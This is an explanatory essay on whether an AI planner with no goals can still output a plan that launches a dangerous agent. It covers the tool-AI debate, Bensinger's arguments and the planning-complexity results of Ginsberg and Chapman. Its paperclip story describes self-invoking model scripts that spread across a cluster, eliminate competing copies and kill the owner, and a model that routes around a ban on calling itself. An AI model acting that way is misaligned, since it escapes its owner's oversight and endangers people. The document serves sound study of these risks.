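# Why an optimal plan for a harmless goal might include building an autonomous agent

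## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One proposal, now more than a decade old, is to build systems that only give advice. Such a system would answer questions or write plans, and a person would read the output and decide what to do. This is appealing because a system that takes no actions and has no goals seems to have no reason or means to do harm.

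A medical example shows why some researchers doubt this. A person asks an advising system for the plan most likely to cure a disease, and the system compares a great many candidates. Most resemble what a competent research director would propose, such as funding certain laboratories and running certain trials in a given order. One candidate is to launch a program that would run the research itself, reading each result as it came in, choosing the next experiment, ordering supplies and hiring staff until the disease was gone. If that plan has the best chance of success, a system that ranks plans by their chance of success will put it first, even if the system has no desire for the program to exist. Raemon (2022) gave a version of this case in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, using a partly fictional dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about a plan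 to cure cancer and an "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions).

The question is whether a system with no wants can still produce something that has them. Here, a system wants an outcome if it selects its actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about, whether or not it has feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) warns against reading human passions into machines, as people do when they complain that the car didn't want to start.

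### Planners, plans and agents

A *planner* is a system that outputs plans or advice and does not itself act on the world. A *plan* is a set of instructions that someone or something else can carry out, possibly including programs to run. The research program can be a candidate only because plans may include programs.

An *optimal plan* is the plan that scores highest on a stated measure. In symbols, let Π be the set of plans under consideration and let S(π) be the score of a plan π, for instance the probability that the disease disappears if someone carries out π. Then the optimal plan is

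π* = argmax S(π), over all π in Π.

In this formula, the optimal plan π* depends on S and Π, not on what the planner wants. If S measures only the probability of a cure, then danger to bystanders and the difficulty of stopping the plan halfway affect a plan's score only where they change that probability. If Π contains only different orderings of clinical trials, the optimal plan cannot be a program, however hard the planner searches. A real planner rarely finds π*. It searches some of the candidates and returns the best one it finds.

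An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time for their expected effect on a goal. For example, a program is an agent if it reads Monday's laboratory results and picks the experiment for Tuesday that it estimates is most likely to lead to a cure. A program that sends the same order to a chemical supplier every Monday is not an agent, because nothing that happens in the laboratory changes what it does.

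Many cases fall in between, and some researchers doubt that the line exists independently of whoever draws it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching a system's behaviour or by probing its internal states. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats agency as a modelling choice. On this view, people attribute features such as memory to a system because this compresses what they know about it and helps them predict it. If that is right, there may be no fact about whether the research program really has a goal. But a person who might need to stop the program only needs to know whether it will keep adjusting its actions towards a cure when something gets in the way.

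A *subagent* is an agent that another system creates to do part or all of its task. A *successor* is an agent that takes over a task from the system that built or designed it. If the research program launches a second program to search for promising compounds but keeps charge of the project, the second program is its subagent. If the planner designs the research program to run the whole project, a person launches it, and nobody consults the planner again, the research program is the planner's successor. An *agent-building plan* is any plan in which one step creates or launches an agent that then pursues the goal.

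### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. Bostrom, who credits Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea in 2008, argues that certain things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can then keep working on its goal, and a reason to keep its final goal unchanged, because a later version with a different goal would stop working on this one. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with almost anything. The thesis applies even to harmless, small goals. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the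 count again and again, as long as checking didn't use up anything that mattered to it and no other action promised more. An agent with the goal of curing one disease could likewise keep testing for a last missed case. Bostrom adds that an agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or has rivals of similar power. He also thinks the thesis can be used to predict an agent's intermediate goals but not its particular actions.

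Bostrom's thesis is about agents, and a planner is not an agent, so applying the thesis to the medical example requires extending its reasoning to plans. If resources help with most goals, then plans that gather resources should be common near the top of any list that ranks plans by their chance of success, no matter who or what made the list. The Wentworth character in Raemon's dialogue makes this argument and also argues that choosing actions for their consequences is itself a simple and effective way to reach goals, so plans that work will tend to include something that chooses actions this way.

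### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known statement of the idea of an AI that advises but does not act in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had repeatedly been asked to look at the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. As he understood it, the institute expected someone to build a vastly superhuman AI that would maximise a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and wanted to make sure that the function was "Friendly", meaning in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome from this plan above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

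Karnofsky's alternative was what he called a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay that argues against the idea, traces it to his 2011 conversations with Jaan Tallinn. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and what other actions would score well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in most software, and so could choose to have it summarise instead of execute. He thought it a "category error" to describe such a program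 as wanting anything. He expected it to misread a question now and then, and so rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

Several of Karnofsky's remarks bear directly on agent-building plans, though he wrote them to answer other objections. When critics told him that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent, he answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a new tool. He was in effect claiming that a successor can keep the limits of the system it replaces. He also suggested that a powerful tool would help people work out a Friendly utility function and test it safely before they plugged it into an agent. So his original proposal already allowed for a planner whose advice leads people to build an agent, though he assumed they would ask for that on purpose.

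Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied within months. He allowed that an advising system might turn out to be the right design, but objected that "just show me the plan" is an English phrase, which someone would have to turn into mathematics before anyone could say whether it was safe. He argued that Karnofsky's sketch left out how the program would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of an action, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. Even route planners don't check every route, and the faster search methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best.

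He worried more about the search for plans when the problems were harder. By his account, computer scientists took decades to produce an algorithm that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that could outdo humans at problems like that would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such a planner would be closer to one that might write a research program than to Google Maps.

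Yudkowsky also borrowed an example from a commenter that casts doubt on the word "only" in "only gives advice". A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The answer is excellent by the measure in the question, and the system did nothing except display text. A planner doesn't order supplies or move money, but somebody reads what it writes, and if the score takes the reader's reaction into account, the text becomes a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky could fairly reply that his tool need not score its own report this way, because it takes the data as fixed, ranks the actions and prints the ranking. Yudkowsky's point was that someone has to design the program to work like that, which is harder than it sounds.

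### Where the danger could sit

Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from not distinguishing between the planner's motives, the content of the plan and the decision to carry it out.

A planner with a goal of its own, such as to keep running, could favour plans that happen to launch copies of itself and describe them in whatever way would persuade a person to go ahead. The danger would then lie in the planner, and the remedy would be to change it. Karnofsky's tool is an attempt to remove this problem. The medical example assumes that the attempt succeeds completely, so the planner has no motives at all.

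The content of the plan can still be dangerous. *Tools versus agents*, a short commentary on Karnofsky's distinction, imagines that someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and gets two plans. One kills everybody, and the other cures all diseases and makes people young and immortal. Both do what the request says. An AI could produce the lethal plan without malice if its score counted suffering and nothing else. A reader can see that the lethal plan is bad, but a plan to build an agent may contain nothing objectionable, because most of the harm, if there is any, lies in choices that the agent has yet to make. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a language model with no wants that proposes a script that queries the model as a way to get paperclips. The essay argues that the danger comes from a planner being good enough at general tasks to bring dangerous options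 within reach.

A person then has to carry out the plan. Karnofsky relied heavily on this step, since a person can always discard a tool's suggestion. How much protection it gives depends on how well people can judge the plans. Raemon doubts that people can tell which plans are unfriendly, and thinks they may have to read a very large number before they reach a good one. Yudkowsky gave the example of a planner that returns a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein cures cancer. Its explanation might be impossible for any human to check. He also noted that a great deal of software acts without asking because getting human approval is more trouble than it is worth, as when a car applies stability control. Karnofsky had heard a related worry, that people would deliberately launch agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this called for security to stop people from launching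 unsafe agents, not better theories of what makes an agent friendly.

The decision to carry out a plan also matters more when the plan involves building an agent. Someone following a conventional research plan can stop after any step and reconsider, but someone who launches the research program approves one step, and the program then chooses thousands of others that nobody has reviewed. Whether the person can still stop the program depends on its design, which is part of the plan.

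People who grant that the planner has no motives take four main positions. Some hold that the harder a planner searches for the plan most likely to work, the likelier it is to return a plan that includes an agent, whatever the planner is like inside. Some critics reply that training never produces a planner that reaches the optimum, so conclusions about the best possible plan may not apply to the plans that real systems write. Others are willing to suppose a very strong search but doubt that it would end in an agent, because a general agent takes a lot of resources to build and run, and a narrower program or an ordinary project will usually achieve the goal with fewer. A fourth group accepts that agent-building plans will sometimes rank highest but thinks the problem is manageable, either because people can build agents within limits, such as not resisting correction or shutdown, or because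 they can keep agent-building plans out of the planner's output.

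## The case that a planner without wants can still propose an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the 2022 essay with the paperclip script, works through one example of how a system that wants nothing could propose an agent. The essay first makes the system look as harmless as possible, then pauses to ask readers who expect trouble to name the step where it will arise.

### The paperclip script

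The imagined system is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue, with some extra training to answer questions well. It has no wants, and nothing in its training rewarded it for gathering resources or becoming a better thinker. It has no memory from one run to the next, and a single pass through its network amounts to about ten seconds of coherent human thought. It has no information about the date or who is using it, and no preference for acting on the real world over a fictional one. Its abilities consist of memorised material and special-purpose tricks, with no general reasoning core that someone could run for longer. But its intuition is a standard deviation or two better than that of any human who has ever lived.

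The owner needs a lot of paperclips and asks the model for the best way to get them by tomorrow. The model recommends two online shops. That would work, but the owner likes using the model for brainstorming and types "whats a better way?" The model replies with a shell script, a short text file of commands that a computer runs in order.

The script starts with a fixed passage of text that explains it is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow and gives a command for querying the model again. The script sends the passage to the model and asks for a list of ideas, one per line. For each idea, it sends the passage again and asks for code to implement that idea. Then it runs whatever code comes back, without showing it to anyone, and goes on to the next idea.

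Each copy of the model starts with no memory, but the fixed passage at the start of its input gives it the goal and the means of starting more copies, so the code that one copy writes can call others. The author considers even this short script an agent, because it has a stated goal and a small routine that optimises for it. That is a little generous, since the script as written draws up its list once and works through it without checking whether the earlier ideas produced any paperclips. It would adjust to results only if one of the copies wrote code to do that.

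None of this requires the model to want anything. To come up with the script, it only needed to know that models like itself can write simple programs, and that turning a list of ideas into programs and running them is an effective way to try the ideas out. The owner had asked for something better than shopping, and this was a plausible answer. The model didn't even know how to call itself. Its prompt described it as a language model, and it made up a command that looked realistic. (The script also misspells a variable, so the second request would go out with the idea missing.)

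One reader who commented on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that a text predictor may have no wants, but the characters whose words it predicts do. The author's explanation partly supports this, since it says the model suggests what a helpful agent would suggest. The wants of helpful people may therefore have shaped the answer. But the model can still give that answer without any purpose of its own, which is all the argument requires.

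The essay has two endings. In one, the owner reads the script, sees that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and takes the original advice instead. In the other, the owner runs the script. It might crash, because code is fragile and the model guessed at much of what it needed to know, or it might submit many purchases and do no lasting damage.

Or a copy of the model might infer from its input that it is one part of a badly coordinated program with a deadline, and suggest measuring the time left and telling later copies. The original script is fixed, so the copy that implements this suggestion has to write a new version of the whole program. Copies inside the new version suggest further improvements. One learns from the machine's command history how to reach the other computers in the cluster, and the programs spread. Many duplicate each other's work until one branch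 starts recording its results in a database, becomes much better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The underlying model is no smarter than it was at the start, but by then a large collection of programs is improving itself and pursuing paperclips ruthlessly, and the owner dies.

The second half of the story is much weaker than the first. A good programmer could do each step in the takeover, but many steps have to go right, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely that is. One critic in the comments thought the essay read more like a story than an argument. The critic also objected to treating planning and agency as separate stages, because someone who carries out a plan has to keep thinking along the way. The author replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, as needed. The first half is stronger because a model needs very little to propose a script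 like this one, and products in which a model starts more copies of itself are now common.

The author also imagines an owner who forbids the model to call itself. The model then recommends getting another model and asking that one for the script. A second owner wants only advice on running a paperclip factory and ends up with self-replicating nanomachines that would kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. A third asks only for help with technologies that already exist. The model greatly improves computers, which makes AI easier to build, and someone else builds a lethal AI. In the last two cases the plan contains no agent. The author thinks agents are only the most convenient of several dangerous tools.

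### One line of code away

The essay grew out of a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written on Astral Codex Ten about a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo had proposed a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan, and suggested giving it hypothetical situations. He distinguished producing a plan that would achieve a goal from trying to achieve a goal in one's own situation.

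Yudkowsky granted that a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations would be somewhat safer, though he doubted that training would reliably produce one. If somebody fed it a description of the real world, he said, it would produce the plans that a dangerous agent would follow, without any internal change. He concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning", not from caring about reality, as people had thought. The moderator anticipated the objection that the planner only describes plans, whereas an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this is a real difference, but described it as "only one line of outer shell command".

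Alexander illustrated this with an imaginary, perfect text predictor. If someone asks it to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligent AI does in the world's present situation, it has to predict every action correctly. It must therefore contain an accurate model of such an agent, and it lacks only a connection from that model to something that can act. Alexander found this less alarming than many other scenarios because the system isn't trying to make that connection, although he thought Yudkowsky might fear that training would create it by accident.

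In the paperclip story, the owner of the model only asks for a better idea, and the planner's answer includes the connection that turns a planner into an agent. Yudkowsky's version needs a person who decides to make that connection, which the paperclip owner never considers.

### Arguments about the whole space of plans

In Raemon's dialogue, the Wentworth character ranks every possible plan to cure cancer by how likely it is to work, and points out that he hasn't mentioned anyone choosing or acting. He expects most of the plans that might work to involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people.

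The "bad for people" part of the argument depends on how many bits it takes to specify something, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. The character argues that choosing actions for their consequences takes few bits to specify, while human values take a great many. So only a tiny share of the plans that acquire power will happen to do so in a way that respects those values. He thinks that people who picture an oracle writing a hundred plans, about half of them reasonable, have badly underestimated how many possible plans there are.

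Rob Bensinger made a similar claim in 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the institute that Karnofsky criticised was later called. He considers a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that could be written in some formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve a technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a human brain as software at high speed). He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

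Bensinger's first reason is that anything able to do this would normally have to gain enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. He adds that the plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. He counts people as both, because their bodies, food, water and air are usable material and they might build a rival AI. He grants that a few successful plans would be safe, but he thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of the task rather than from something murky about agents.

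In a reply that Bensinger copied into the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Ngo objected that agents trying to achieve goals were exactly what worried him. Another reader sided with Bensinger and said that instrumental convergence is a property of problems rather than agents.

Another reader believed Bensinger's claim about random plans, but mainly because they expected such a plan to amount to running a dubious program on a computer cluster and doing what it said. They expected the program to be an extremely capable AI. The argument seemed nearly circular to them, because the plan already included the danger of AI. Bensinger answered that this only added a step to the explanation of how the plan does damage. He also preferred to talk about sequences of actions, because people who hear that a program is dangerous tend to think they are safe if they keep it away from equipment.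 They overlook that a person who follows the program's plan does the same job as the equipment.

The reader's guess is plausible, because a program is a very short way to write down a great deal of work. If short plans are likelier to come up and the task is extremely hard, many of the successful plans will be instructions to run something that does the thinking. (Whether a plan for a hard task *must* contain a reasoner is a separate dispute.)

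### The best plan and a typical plan

These arguments run together a claim about the plan at the top of the ranking and a claim about most of the plans that work. A little mathematics separates them. Take the score S(π) to be the probability that plan π succeeds, and let ℓ(π) be its length in bits. Length makes no difference to which plan is optimal. In Bensinger's random draw, on the usual reading of "weighted by length", each extra bit halves a plan's weight, so the chance of drawing π, given that the plan succeeds, is proportional to

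2^(−ℓ(π)) × S(π).

Suppose an ordinary research programme has a 60% chance of curing a disease. A second version, which also seizes laboratories and disables rivals, has a 90% chance and takes only ten more bits to write. A planner looking for the best plan returns the second version. In the random draw, which favours shorter plans and plans more likely to succeed, the ordinary version is about 680 times more likely to come up, because being ten bits shorter multiplies its weight by 1,024 and its lower chance of success divides that by only 1.5.

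A reader of Bensinger's post raised the same difficulty without the arithmetic, and couldn't see why lethal plans would dominate if plans only had to succeed. The answer depends on how hard the task is. If every ordinary plan has almost no chance of success, as may be true of whole-brain emulation, S(π) is close to zero for all of them and only the powerful plans remain. If ordinary plans have a fair chance, as they might with some diseases, most successful plans could be harmless while the optimal plan is still dangerous. So the random draw is a poor guide to a planner that searches hard for the best plan. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that it isn't a good approximation of machine learning systems either, and critics have pressed him on which plans trained systems would really produce.

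### The argument in numbered steps

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a standard version of the argument that advanced AI will end in disaster, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, replied that people's actual reasons are a probabilistic update on many lines of evidence and don't form a crisp deduction. The narrower argument about planners is easier to set out, though its steps are also only probable:

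1. The planner looks for the plan with the best chance of reaching a stated goal, and the plans it considers include some that launch programs. (An assumption about the design.)
2. For some goals that people care about, a plan that launches an agent has a better chance than any plan that doesn't. (Empirical.)
3. The planner searches well enough, and knows enough about what programs can do, to find such a plan and rank it first. (Empirical.)
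4. So for those goals the planner will return an agent-building plan, whether or not it wants anything. (Follows from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Someone will carry out the plan. (Empirical, and a claim about people.)
6. The agent will be capable of serious harm, and pursuing its goal will lead it to do that harm. (Partly empirical. It also depends on instrumental convergence and on how easily a stated goal leaves out things that people value.)
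7. So a planner that wants nothing can set off serious harm. (Follows from 4, 5 and 6.)

Someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject the conclusion. In the ending where the owner declines to run the script and gets the paperclips from a shop, all four steps are true. Step 5 seems a fairly safe prediction about people in general. One commenter joked that programmers were already connecting language models to their command lines, and added more seriously that "someone is going to run that code".

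Step 2 covers "some goals", and much of the disagreement is about which ones. In the discussion of Raemon's dialogue, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, among them beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anybody, and Ngo guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should be grouped with the dangerous tasks, and nobody gave him a precise answer. One person suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and how much it involves the real world, and Ngo asked why tasks should become dangerous at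 any particular level of either.

The chess case also shows how much depends on step 1. A chess program considers only legal moves. Another commenter imagined an oracle that could recommend any action and searched for the surest way to win. It advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. The goal is still to win the game, and the plan is bad only because the set of allowed plans is larger.

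### From an agent to a dangerous agent

Being an agent isn't enough to make something dangerous. A program that reschedules a laboratory's deliveries when a lorry is late is an agent by any ordinary definition, but nobody need fear it. The paperclip story's author says much the same in the comments, pointing out that a dog has goals and acts on them, and that this alone doesn't make it a threat. A nuclear weapon has no goals, but a great deal of optimisation went into it. To get from "a working plan often contains an agent" to "the agent is dangerous", the argument needs the claim behind step 6, that most goals turn out badly for people when something capable pursues them hard.

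Yudkowsky had argued for this years earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a device that rewinds time until a stated outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. The device has no mind and no malice. It produces a future that fits the description, which didn't require her to be alive and unhurt. Adding that condition would still leave room for some other disaster, because a complete list of conditions would have to cover everything people care about.

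The paperclip essay credits Yudkowsky's post and describes itself as largely the same thought experiment. Yudkowsky's device searches through possible futures, but in the essay the search happens earlier, during training, and the finished model simply gives good answers. This makes the essay's system more realistic but the bad outcome less certain. A device that searches every future will find any outcome the wish did not exclude, whereas a model with good intuition may just suggest what people usually do, as the essay's model did when it recommended two online shops.

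A commenter on the essay gave a more general reason to expect hard optimisation to go badly. Human life depends on very many quantities staying within narrow ranges, such as the oxygen in the air and the virulence of viruses. Pushing any one thing to an extreme moves the world far from its present state, and most states that far away are outside those ranges. The essay's author agreed and added that making one thing extreme makes other things extreme too. For example, a baseball travelling as fast as physically possible also gives off a great deal of radiation.

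The same commenter had pointed out that many extreme results are harmless, such as the length of a piece of wood measured to the nearest atom. The author agreed and attributed this to how little room such a small domain leaves for optimisation, but added that the means of getting the measurement could still be dangerous. An extremely accurate laboratory instrument would be safe, but the shortest program that would get the measurement done if somebody ran it might not be. Step 6 is therefore weakest for agents with a narrow range of possible actions and strongest for those that can use any means they find.

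The Wentworth character's point about bits also has a gap. It shows that few goals would include human values by luck, but a plan can be safe without spelling those values out. An instruction to stop after each experiment and wait for a doctor's approval takes very few bits, so agents under supervision needn't be rare in the space of plans. But if waiting for approval lowers the chance of a cure more than the doctor's corrections raise it, a planner that scores only the chance of a cure will rank the unsupervised agent higher. To prevent this, whoever asks the question would have to include the approval step in the score or limit the planner to plans that contain it.

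## Why a plan for an unpredictable world may have to contain a reasoner

The numbered argument depends on the claim that, for some goals, a plan that launches an agent has a better chance of success than any plan that doesn't. One reason to believe this is that the world is hard to predict and plans have a limited length. A *reasoner* is a person or program that takes in new information and works out what to do about it. It has to deal only with the events that occur, while a plan written out in full beforehand needs an instruction for everything that might happen.

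Suppose a research programme runs 20 experiments one after another, each with two possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan has to choose one first experiment, two possible second ones, four possible third ones and so on, for a total of 1,048,575 decisions. A scientist who waits for each result makes 20. If every decision takes a day of thought, the scientist needs 20 days and the author of the complete plan needs about 2,870 years, nearly all of it for results that never occur.

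### Ginsberg's count

Planning researchers argued about this in the 1980s, when they were working out how to control robots. Classical planning programs started from a known situation and produced a fixed sequence of actions. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed specifying only the goal and working out beforehand a reaction to each anticipated situation, including sabotage. The robot would use this "universal plan" by reading its sensors, looking up its situation and acting.

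The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that the table would be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of basic actions, and then counted such functions. Say the robot has n sensors, each of which reports yes or no. If the readings are independent, every combination can occur, so there are 2^n situations. If there are a basic actions, and the plan switches each of them on or off in each situation, the number of different universal plans is

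(2^a)^(2^n).

He also counted the circuits that could store such a plan. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes two yes/no signals and puts out one. There are 16 types of gate, because two inputs have four combinations and the gate can give either output for each. A circuit with g gates has 2g gate inputs and a connections to the actions, and each of these can come from any of g + n signals (the outputs of the gates and the sensors). So there are at most

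16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of size g. Each circuit stores one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates. Ginsberg set the two counts equal, solved for g and concluded that one should expect a universal plan to need on the order of 2^n gates.

The smallest case is a plan that only decides whether to act or wait, so that a = 1:

| Sensors (n) | Situations (2^n) | Gates for a typical act-or-wait plan |
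|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 20 million |

The last column comes from solving for g numerically. It is smaller than 2^n because the choice of wiring for each gate can also carry some of the information. Schoppers's *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) makes a similar correction and finds that a plan for w situations should grow on average in proportion to w / log w. The correction hardly affects the argument, because ten more sensors still multiply the number of gates by roughly 500 or more, and thirty yes/no facts are very few for a medical research programme.

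Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can form a single stack in 9! = 362,880 orders, and using several stacks adds more arrangements. The plan needs an action for each arrangement, unless the sensors report something more useful than which blocks have nothing on top.

He also borrowed an example from Schoppers, in which a baby wanders about and knocks the blocks over. If the baby keeps moving the first block while Ginsberg fetches the second, he won't go on putting it back forever. He might carry both blocks at once, or put the second one down first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. What he does may depend on whose baby it is. The author of a table would have to think of all this beforehand. (Someone who approved a plan to stack blocks probably didn't have the bathroom in mind either.)

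Nils Nilsson, another planning researcher, had suggested making "plan" one of the actions in the table, and Ginsberg agreed that this solved the problem. The table then covers the usual situations, and in the others the robot calls a planner that works out an answer on the spot. Ginsberg had no objection to planning for likely contingencies, or even vaguely likely ones. But he thought that anyone who did so had to either expect to plan again when something unlikely happened or accept that design decisions would permanently limit the robot.

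### The unrolled research plan

In a 2022 comment on Raemon's dialogue, Nate Soares of MIRI applied similar reasoning to AI systems that only give advice. He imagined a reasoner doing biological experiments and asked what would happen if someone tried to "unroll" it into a plan that didn't contain it. The plan would be a decision tree that soon becomes enormous, and even with unlimited memory there wouldn't be enough time to write it. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink one's concepts, and whoever wrote the tree would have to do this for every hypothetical result, including ones that imply a different physics from the real one. Soares concluded that a reasoner is a way of compressing a plan, since an instruction to do some science and digest the actual results takes only one line.

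He then listed what an oracle could output when given such a task. It could report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of memory and time, and either answer would be useless. It could return a plan that involves running a reasoner during the work. Or it could request live observations and answer each one with a single immediate action, which by default nobody could interpret. If the plan runs a reasoner, people have to *align* that reasoner, which means making it reliably aim at what they want. If the oracle requests live observations, they have to align the oracle itself, and calling it an "oracle" has only given them false comfort.

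Ginsberg's engineering solution was to invoke a planner. In Soares's view, this brings the danger back, because a person who hoped to avoid building an agent now has to trust something that makes its decisions during the work. Neither claims that a reasoner is dangerous merely because it reasons. A chess program is harmless, even though it has to compute its moves during play because chess has too many possible games for anyone to write out the replies in advance.

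### How much structure can save

Ginsberg's proof covers arbitrary response tables, in which knowing the right action in one situation doesn't help you find the right action in another. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (*AI Magazine*, 1989), objects that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because it would take computation exponential in the number of pixels. Business data processing would likewise take work exponential in the number of records. In practice, many of the theoretically possible inputs never occur, and sorting the rest into categories takes fairly little computation.

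Ginsberg saw that his count might seem to prove planning impossible too, since a computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates. He answered that people do manage to figure out what to do, and that this depends partly on an environment that behaves predictably. But if a program of modest size can work out the right response in every situation, the responses aren't arbitrary, because the program is a short description of them. The count therefore can't show that a plan must contain a reasoner, and it leaves open whether something much simpler could describe the same responses.

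Chapman's simpler example was Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It copies any stack of lettered blocks, such as one that spells "fruitcake", and he demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10^56 possible arrangements. Its decision circuit has 152 gates. It has no model of the world, only a few markers that keep track of places in the scene. One marker sits on the block to copy next. Blockhead finds another block with the same letter, moves whatever is on top of it to the table, adds the block to the new stack and moves the marker up by one. It never records which blocks it cleared away, so it treats all arrangements that differ only in those blocks the same way.

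The figure of 152 gates leaves out Blockhead's visual system, which had direct access to the data on the simulated blocks. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding special sensors, including one that measured how much of the word was finished. Chapman answered this kind of worry by saying that his visual operations, apart from reading letters, were general ones that human vision also seems to have. Even so, Blockhead shows that a plan can cope with a huge number of situations without a reasoner. Blockhead observes the world as it acts but doesn't estimate or compare anything.

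Stacking blocks suits this architecture, though. Chapman and Philip Agre had earlier built Pengi, a game-playing program with the same architecture, and Chapman thought the best criticisms of it were that it worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and was blind to certain kinds of novel situation. These weaknesses matter little for stacking blocks but a great deal for medical research, where much of the work is dealing with novel situations.

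Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, also replied to Ginsberg. He described a universal plan as a cache, a store of reactions to classes of situations, which saves time but takes more space. He thought both extremes of this trade-off undesirable and defended using more space. According to his 1994 paper, N blocks have roughly N^N possible situations, but actual universal plans for stacking them grow only as N^3. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N^3 is 729. Schoppers attributed the saving to variables, which allow a single instruction to move whatever is on top of the block you need, whichever blocks are involved.

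In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) began with a distinction he took to be common ground. Some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others specify actions for only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He had only ever objected to the first kind.

Peter Jonsson and Christer Backstrom addressed part of the dispute with a proof in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996). They showed that no method gives small, fast and complete universal plans for all planning problems, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false (that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse). A plan is small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, fast if the time it takes to choose each action is limited in the same way, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.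 Their proof uses planning problems in which reaching the goal amounts to solving a logic puzzle, so a small, fast, complete plan would give a quick way to solve every puzzle of a given size.

The task becomes easy if one of the requirements is dropped. A plan that can be huge can store the whole table and look up each action quickly, and one that can be slow can be a planner of fixed size, which finds the shortest plan from the present situation, carries out its first step and then starts again. So for the hardest problems, a plan of reasonable length has to do a lot of computation while it is being carried out. This is the best support for the argument from length. But the result is about whole families of problems as they grow, and Jonsson and Backstrom expected small, fast plans to solve many interesting classes of them. It can't show whether a particular disease belongs to an easy class.

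Whether a plan needs a reasoner also depends on how good the result has to be. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding some way to stack the blocks is quite easy, but finding the best way is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Jonsson and Backstrom cite Bart Selman's related result that, if another standard conjecture holds, some stacking goals have no small, fast universal plan that gives the shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead can use a simple routine, taking any block with the right letter however much is piled on top, because it doesn't have to use the fewest moves. Likewise, a fixed procedure may be enough if someone asks for *a* decent plan to cure a disease, but asking for the plan most likely to work gives the planner more reason to include something that reasons.

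### The chess instructions

Soares used chess as his example of a task where an oracle can't write the moves down in advance. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue doubted this. They thought a talented coach could write instructions in plain English that would beat them at least once. They also thought there might be a readable set of instructions that gave them better-than-even odds of beating a particular expert once, by exploiting unnoticed patterns in that expert's play.

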